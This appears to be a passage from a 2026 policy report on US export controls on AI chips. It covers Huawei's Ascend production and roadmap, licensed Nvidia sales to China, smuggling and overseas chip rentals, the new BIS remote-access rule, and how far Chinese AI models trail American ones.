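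These differences are small beside the gap with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, about 25 times Huawei's output. Even at the favourable end of Epoch's range, Huawei would produce only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch sells no chips and has published its model, but nearly all the model's inputs are analysts' estimates.

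### What are 160,000 Ascend 950DTs worth?

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Each chip can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. The TPP of 160,000 chips would total about 1.28 billion, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s at 15,800 each. On Epoch's estimate, Nvidia produces that much computing power in about 31 hours.

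The conversion understates how useful the chips would be for some work. DeepSeek plans to use the data centre to run finished models, a task for which memory bandwidth can matter more than calculating speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, the 160,000 chips equal about 191,000 H100s. The 950DT can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. A company that stores its models in 4 bits could get about 2,000 trillion operations per second from a 950DT, roughly an H100's speed with 8-bit numbers.

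For other work, the conversion overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. A chip reaches peak speed only when the software keeps every circuit busy, and Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. ServerNews reports that engineers at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, consider this software barrier much lower than it was 18 months ago. They have an interest in saying so, though DeepSeek has also released tools that make Ascend chips easier to use.

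The order is also a plan. Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes 320,000 950DTs, so DeepSeek alone would need half of the year's production.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them, and sells these groups of linked chips under the name SuperPoD. Xu said in 2025 that each Huawei chip lagged behind Nvidia's because American sanctions prevented the company from using TSMC, but that Huawei had long experience building networks, according to China Daily.

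The fastest network inside one of Nvidia's current systems connects 72 GPUs in a single rack. Each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all 72 send at once. Data that leaves the rack travels on a separate network at about 100 gigabytes per second per GPU. Programmers therefore try to keep closely related work inside one rack.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with each chip connected at about 400 gigabytes per second. Copper cables can't carry such fast signals from rack to rack, so Huawei uses optical fibre. The system needs almost 7,000 optical modules to turn electrical signals into light and back, and these modules use power and sometimes fail. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that the CloudMatrix was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but used almost four times as much electricity, so each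 calculation took about 2.3 times as much energy. A Chinese operator with plenty of electricity may accept this, but a foreign customer who can buy from Nvidia has less reason to.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 chips. On peak speed that equals about 4,100 H100s, or 17 of Nvidia's racks with 72 B300s each. Huawei couldn't give every chip a full-speed path to every other at this size, so it arranged the network in layers:

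1. A rack holds 64 chips.
2. Sixteen racks form a group of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight of these groups.

Huawei advertises a link speed equivalent to about 1 terabyte per second in each direction for every chip. This is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to pass through switches that thousands of other chips share, and it may arrive much more slowly. Huawei hasn't published figures that would show the difference.

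How much this matters depends on the model. Many recent language models consist of separate parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and calculates less, and try to keep most of the traffic local. If the software does this badly, the chips lose time waiting for data.

Huawei's statements about how many systems it has installed are hard to check. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain about 384,000 processors, which is plausible because Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs in 2025.

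The claims about the Ascend 950 are less consistent. On 17 September 2026, Huawei said that the Atlas 950 had entered large-scale commercial use. At a press session the same day, which Huawei (2026) later published, Xu said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing. He also described the available supply of the 950PR as "not very big", which is hard to reconcile with Huawei making 750,000 of them, if it is.

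Huawei also says that a customer is installing a cluster of 256,000 cards and that its design can make a million processors work as one computer. If the cluster uses 950DTs, it would take four-fifths of Huawei's output for the year, by Epoch's estimate. In that case, Huawei could not supply both the cluster and DeepSeek's order in 2026 unless they are the same project.

Other Chinese firms have adopted the same approach. Sugon and Lenovo showed linked systems at a Shanghai conference in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The chip designer Moore Threads plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with JD Cloud.

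### Does Huawei have chips to spare?

A producer outside the controls can undermine them abroad only if it has spare capacity. Huawei's Xu told reporters in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. He said it sells limited amounts to countries where demand is especially strong, but did not name them.

Huawei's prices support this claim, although the company might be making it to reassure Chinese customers or to avoid more American restrictions. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. A company with idle production lines would usually cut prices to win orders. The increase could also reflect Huawei's stronger position now that Nvidia's best chips are hard to get in China, but that position also depends on short supply.

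Huawei is nevertheless looking for customers abroad. Bloomberg has reported that it is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and Tom's Hardware reported a plan to enter the South Korean market with the Atlas 950. The Chinese government supports a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, so Huawei may sell some systems abroad for political reasons, even though for now every exported chip leaves one fewer for the Chinese customers who are waiting. A few showcase projects would help it recruit programmers and learn what foreign buyers want.

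Foreign buyers must also consider American law. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used certain Huawei Ascend chips without permission risked breaking its rules, because the chips probably depended on American technology. A bank or telephone company that does business in the United States might avoid the chips for that reason alone.

China could have spare chips to export later if it overcomes its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch estimates that Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic case for 2030, in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it might be enough to supply some foreign customers with large quantities.

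### Huawei's roadmap to 2029

Huawei has announced a new generation of chips for every year through 2029. The table uses the specifications that Tom's Hardware published after the company's September conference. Only the 950PR was certainly on sale by then.

| Chip | Planned release | TPP | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
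| 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 3.6 | 38.4 |

TPP rises faster than 8-bit speed because Huawei plans to improve 4-bit calculation most. The 960DT would roughly match the calculating speed of Nvidia's H200, which went on sale about three years earlier. Chinese companies may now buy the H200 with a licence. Huawei has brought the 960DT's launch forward by three quarters from late 2027, which suggests that the design work is going well but doesn't show that SMIC and the memory makers can produce the chip in volume.

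Nvidia's Rubin GPU, due in late 2026, has more than twice the 8-bit speed that Huawei plans to reach in 2029. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind through 2030.

SMIC's processes will improve little before 2029, so most of the planned gains have to come from putting more or larger dies in each package. In the longer term, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei says it has mass-produced a phone chip this way, with 53.5 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). AI processors are much harder to stack because they are larger and give off far more heat. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with only 1 or 2 per cent of two-layer stacks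 of 800-square-millimetre dies. Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030.

Export controls do not cover most of the machines used for this kind of stacking. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of tools that bond individual dies to a wafer, and the Austrian company EV Group makes tools that bond whole wafers together. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Stacking three or more layers would also require etching and deposition machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, and the United States already restricts sales by the first two, which are American.

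## How do controlled chips and their computing power still reach China?

Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. They buy some under American licences, get others from smugglers, and rent others in data centres abroad. All three routes can provide access to chips far above the threshold of 4,800 TPP.

### Licensed sales

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The January 2026 policy put this into practice. An exporter has to vouch for the buyer's security and customer screening, and it also has to satisfy three conditions about supply:

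- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips.
- Production for China must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP of a product shipped to China must not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there.

The 50 per cent cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own quota and China's total supply has no fixed limit.

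The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It chooses its own sample, and BIS can disqualify it at any time, according to the Federal Register.

The testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25 per cent. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia has to bring the chips there from Taiwan for testing before exporting them. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips unless they help to build up the American technology industry. The law firm Covington (2026) concluded that the tariff would presumably apply to chips bound for China when they entered the country for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the import instead.

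### 3.4 million requested, 879,868 approved

In November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing data. The table combines these data with later statements by BIS and Nvidia.

| Date | Event | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Nvidia and AMD ask to sell AI chips to China | 3.4 million chips |
| By May 2026 | BIS approves about a quarter of them | 879,868 chips |
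| 14 July 2026 | The head of BIS tells Congress how many H200s have gone to China | "Very few" |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia sells licensed chips to China | $2.4 billion |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped | No further shipments |

BIS approved all the chips that Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD requested, but only 75,000 of the about 950,000 that Alibaba requested, according to *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford). Tencent's total was 150,000. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) suggests that this total combined two approvals, one for Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips to Tencent and one for AMD to sell about as many to a Tencent subsidiary. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a similar pair of approvals. Because 75,000 recurs so often, BIS was probably using it as a limit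 on each supplier's sales to one customer.

The data list these orders as "not shipped". This is consistent with Nvidia's later sales, because the approvals run only to May and shipments had barely begun by July. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

The Chinese government caused much of the delay. In January it reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. It first allowed sales in the quarter that ended in July, when they made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The share rose to 2.2 per cent in the next quarter.

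Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold for $2.4 billion, but at $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be 69,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved for both suppliers by May. If Kessler was right, nearly all of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026 must have been something other than licensed H200s, such as older H20s, weaker cards that need no licence, or smuggled chips.

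Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, announced the halt on an earnings call and said the company's sales forecast no longer included these chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Her statement did not cover AMD. The Senate Banking Committee is due to interview Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the approvals on 17 December, and House members want to hear from him in the new year, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026).

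The technical limits had little influence on how many H200s reached China. Every H200 meets them, so the quantity depended on BIS's discretion, China's import policy and Nvidia's decision to stop. The limits also could not determine which buyers were acceptable. In January 2025, before BIS approved the sales, the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies that it accuses of aiding China's military. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after their approvals. Those three had also been on a version that the Pentagon published in February and then withdrew. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

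### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates vary widely. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is more informative than the median because CNAS had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

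The *Financial Times* instead examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the deals. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States stopped sales of the H20. This is better evidence for the sales it covers, but it leaves out any that the newspaper did not find.

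Criminal cases provide firmer evidence about a smaller number of chips:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Officials suspected that the servers contained Nvidia chips and wanted to know where they had gone after reaching Malaysia.
- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people in Florida over exports that included 400 A100s.
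- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over sales of about $2.5 billion in servers to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the three conspired to send some of the servers on to China.

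At $30,000 each, the chips in the $160 million case would number about 5,300, or 4 per cent of the CNAS median estimate for one year. Prosecutions can't show the size of the whole trade, because they cover only what investigators find. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The American government is investigating claims that Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies the claims. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products.

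Large purchases alone are weak evidence of smuggling by a company like Megaspeed, which rents out computing power. Until November 2026, a cloud company in Southeast Asia could apparently buy thousands of advanced chips and rent them to Chinese customers without breaking American law. To prove diversion, investigators would have to show that chips left the data centres where Megaspeed was supposed to keep them.

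Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions about the case in a closed session with House members on 1 December 2026 and at a public Senate hearing two days later. He had previously denied that chips were being diverted to China. In the closed session he conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips there, but he did not say that Megaspeed was involved, according to lawmakers quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reported that he repeated the concession in public. He did not estimate how many chips had been smuggled.

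In his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. These statements are about what Nvidia and Huang believed, so they could be true even if a customer did divert chips.

The hearings also raised doubts about how careful Nvidia's checks were. After its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified on 2 December, Mast compared the company's controls to those of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Teter spoke behind closed doors, so this is one critic's account. Nvidia had announced a board committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, and by the Senate hearing it had created a chief compliance officer post. It has also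 introduced Fleet Intelligence software, partly to help detect smuggling.

Any control based on performance is vulnerable to smuggling. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP before selling it, but TPP is the same wherever the chip is, so enforcement after the first sale depends on knowing the chip's location. Before November 2026, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia usually needed no licence, so American officials did not routinely review the sale.

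### Why renting a chip was not an export

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model on Nvidia's B200s. A data centre in Malaysia buys the chips and sells access to them. The company's engineers send their program and data over the internet, the chips do the calculations without leaving Malaysia, and the engineers download the finished model.

American export law applies to shipments of goods, software and technology. BIS had advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The Malaysian company could therefore lawfully import the chips and rent them out.

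For some customers, renting chips abroad was better than buying them under licence. The B200 exceeds both limits in the January 2026 policy, so BIS would normally refuse to let Nvidia sell it to China. A Chinese company could still rent B200s in another country, without paying the 25 per cent tariff or waiting for China's permission to import them.

In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. This clearly covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, and BIS confirmed the requirement in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the rule did not expressly mention Chinese companies that only rented computing capacity. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the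 largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

These imports can't be used to measure Chinese rentals, because the same data centres serve local and American customers and some chips may have gone on to China. A few rental arrangements are public. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If each has the B200's TPP of 36,000, they total about 83 million TPP, equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of similar access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

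Renting out chips leaves the United States with more control than selling them. The operator can cut off a customer or record how the customer uses the chips, and it needs American suppliers for its next chips. BIS has none of these means of control once a chip is in China. This is an argument for supervising rentals instead of banning them.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows the operator will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The restricted countries are Macau and 24 states under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews these licence applications case by case.

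An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760. The Vanguard USA gives the rounded figure of 750. The limit allows fewer of the newer chips:

| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

A customer just below the limit gets about the same 8-bit computing power from H100s as from B200s. B300s provide a third less, because their higher total processing performance (TPP) comes only from 4-bit calculation.

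The limit is low compared with earlier proposals. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence. But 750 H100s are still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed for AI. This would take about five months on 760 chips, compared with about two months on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. A company would also need capacity for experiments and failed runs, and the largest models now take far more computing than V3 did.

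BIS adds up the computing capacity within one data centre, or across data centres that work together as one. It apparently would not add together capacity that a company rents from unconnected operators. This matters more for running a finished model, because separate copies can answer different users, than for training, which requires chips to exchange results constantly.

The rule also covers indirect customers. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an operator can reach the limit through a customer in Europe that trains models for a Chinese company. Operators therefore have to learn about their customers' customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

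Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. Katten notes that this contradicts BIS's introduction to the rule, which seems to require operators of these systems to get a licence after 90 days.

### Five countries and a 90-day deadline

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will review applications case by case, taking into account each country's export controls and its cooperation with the United States. Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

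Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need the five-country licence if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS every month. Microsoft, for example, could receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without one. But this exemption doesn't cover the limit on remote access. If Microsoft planned to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies, its supplier would need a licence, as it would for a Malaysian operator.

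The rule can also apply to chips already in place. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, which requires its permission even if the chips don't move, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already supply significant computing power to companies from restricted countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January but must obey it in the meantime.

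The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. American officials cannot easily inspect every data centre abroad, so they need local governments to help. A country that fears losing access to Nvidia's chips has a reason to cooperate, but the threat could encourage it to consider other suppliers once those suppliers have chips to spare.

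### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control goods, software and technology when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It doesn't mention renting out computing power. WilmerHale doubts that the act supports every part of the new rule, partly because BIS had urged Congress to grant authority over such rentals in a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

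BIS can answer that most of the rule concerns goods. An exporter needs a licence to ship chips for a particular use, as with older end-use controls on supercomputers. BIS has a weaker case against an operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and now takes on a Chinese customer. The chips have the same owner and stay in the same building, so BIS has to argue that a new remote user amounts to a transfer. Its regulations support that argument because they already define a transfer to include a change of end use, but its earlier advice on cloud computing supports the opposite view.

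BIS also says its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that BIS is applying the requirement retroactively, since the 2023 text did not say that renting counted.

Government officials apparently disagreed about the rule too. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that officials were divided over whether to issue it.

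The 2018 act exempts export controls from much of the law companies usually use to sue federal agencies, and an operator that wins in court would still need BIS's goodwill for its next shipment of chips. So many operators will probably comply with the rule even if the legal argument for it is weak.

### Which route supplies the most?

The available figures cover different periods but can be roughly compared in H100-equivalents. The smuggling figures assume that all the chips in the CNAS estimate were H100s and that all those in the *Financial Times* report were B200s at $60,000 each.

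| Route | What the figure covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | Chips approved by May 2026 | 880,000 to 1.2 million |
| Licensed | Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026 | 69,000 to 96,000 |
| Smuggled | CNAS median for 2024 | 140,000 |
| Smuggled | Sales worth $1 billion in three months of 2025 | 38,000 |
| Rented | INF Tech's chips in Indonesia | 5,200 |

Licensed sales could have supplied China with the most computing power. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every approved chip, they would have supplied at least as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. But smugglers probably supplied more H100-class chips than licensed exporters did until at least July 2026, because the licensed exporters had delivered so few.

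The total number of rented chips is unknown. Southeast Asia's imports suggest it could be large, and a single big contract could be many times larger than the INF Tech arrangement. BIS may get its first systematic count from operators' licence applications by February 2027, but that count would include only the operators that apply.

The three routes can replace one another. With Nvidia's licensed shipments stopped and large rentals under review, Chinese companies have more reason to buy smuggled chips. The new licences for Southeast Asia should make smuggling harder, but they may raise the price smugglers can charge.

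## Have the chip thresholds slowed Chinese AI?

The American controls have left Chinese companies with fewer and slower chips than they wanted, and have raised the price of many of the chips they get. It is much less certain that Chinese AI models came out later or weaker as a result. The effects on chip supply, prices and models each need separate evidence.

A Chinese laboratory that wants 10,000 H100s but can get only 5,000 might still release a good model on time. It could rent the rest abroad at a higher price, use all 5,000 for training and lose revenue by serving fewer customers, or find a training method that needs fewer chips. A late model doesn't prove a chip shortage, because the laboratory may have had less money, worse data or fewer experienced engineers than its rivals.

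### What share of the world's computing power does China have?

Three estimates from 2026 range from 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
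| All chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus capacity rented abroad | About 14% |

The lowest figure, for the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The middle one comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and puts the American share at 72 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest. It added up every source its author could find and reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence range 1.8 to 4.8 million), out of about 20 million worldwide.

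Most of the differences between the estimates disappear when the chips left out of the lowest figure are added to it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled chips account for about 3 per cent of the world total. By ChinaTalk's count, the smaller Chinese chip designers add about 1 per cent and rented capacity about 5 per cent, which brings the total to 14 per cent.

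The estimate of rented capacity is the weakest part of the total because it comes from a simulation with many assumed inputs. Data on Chinese computing are poor in general, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100s' worth of computing power inside China can be roughly checked against a Chinese government speech that a reader of its article pointed to. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's count.

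A national total is also a poor guide to what one laboratory can use. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. China's total is larger, but many companies share it, and some of its chips are old or scattered among small data centres.

The controls explain only part of China's small share, because American companies also spend far more. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts their investment at four to five times that of Chinese companies, but gives no breakdown. If both countries held chips in proportion to that spending, China would have 17 to 20 per cent of their combined total, compared with about 12 per cent on the customs-based estimate. The difference is a crude measure of the controls' effect and may understate it, since Chinese companies might have invested more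 if they could have bought better chips.

The effect on chip quality is easier to see. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's restricted chips outperformed its unrestricted ones by a factor of 23.6, and that the recent change in American policy could reduce that factor to 3.54. Chinese buyers benefit only if the newly eligible chips reach them, and Nvidia has stopped shipping those chips.

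### Higher costs and low prices

Smuggled chips usually cost more than the same chips elsewhere. In one case Epoch AI examined, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, the price rose from $180 million to $230 million.

Chinese chips are also expensive to use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and provides 81,000 H100-equivalents, and that its computers draw 170 megawatts. That is about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The $79,000 includes buildings and cooling, so it isn't comparable with the price of a chip. The power draw can be compared more directly with that of an Nvidia server with eight H100s, which draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

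Yet Chinese companies sell access to their models cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At advertised prices, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

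DeepSeek's low prices show that expensive hardware need not make a model expensive for its users, but they do not prove that its costs are low, because it may be accepting a smaller profit. Low prices may also leave Chinese companies with less money for chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### How many months behind are Chinese models?

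Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a different gap, between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months.

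This method favours the open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the delay grew to six months.

In July 2026, AISI published a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. It used two kinds of test:

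- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- In a simulated company network, the models attempted a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than an older and less capable Anthropic model.

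AISI has few such networks, so it gives the network test less weight, and it warns against applying the results to other abilities. Its tests in 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months, so Chinese models seemed to be catching up. In Epoch AI's general measure, the gap widened slightly, from three months in its previous study to four. A later Epoch AI measurement, listed in its *Open-weight models*, put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months in October.

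Neither the May nor the July result isolates the effect of chip controls, because both compare open models with closed ones rather than comparing the two countries directly. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The leading open models were Chinese in 2026, so the comparison reflects both a company's access to chips and its decision to publish. American companies may also hold back their best models, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

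Tests can also hide part of the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, another LessWrong post, found that public tests understate the delay by almost half compared with private ones. Chinese developers may also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can pass on some of an American model's ability without the computing power that went into it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason a newer Chinese model did poorly on the hardest cyber tests.

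Above all, nobody has measured the gap that would exist without the controls. French and Japanese companies could buy any Nvidia chip, and none of them has led the ECI since 2023 either, so access to chips alone was not enough to take the lead.

### What do Chinese developers say?

Several Chinese AI developers have said publicly that they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because the company had used less computation to train it.

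In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that other Chinese technology leaders were also lowering expectations that month.

A company may exaggerate a chip shortage to get more chips or to excuse a weak model. DeepSeek's explanation is more persuasive because the company gave specifics and pointed out a fault in a product it was promoting. The explanation still doesn't show how much of the shortage the controls caused.

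The laboratories' actions are consistent with their statements. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the preference for Nvidia partly to the unstable, poorly documented software for Chinese chips. Developers can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost.

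Some say Chinese companies already train large models without Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Such a model would show that training without Nvidia is possible, but not that it is as fast or as cheap.

### Better algorithms

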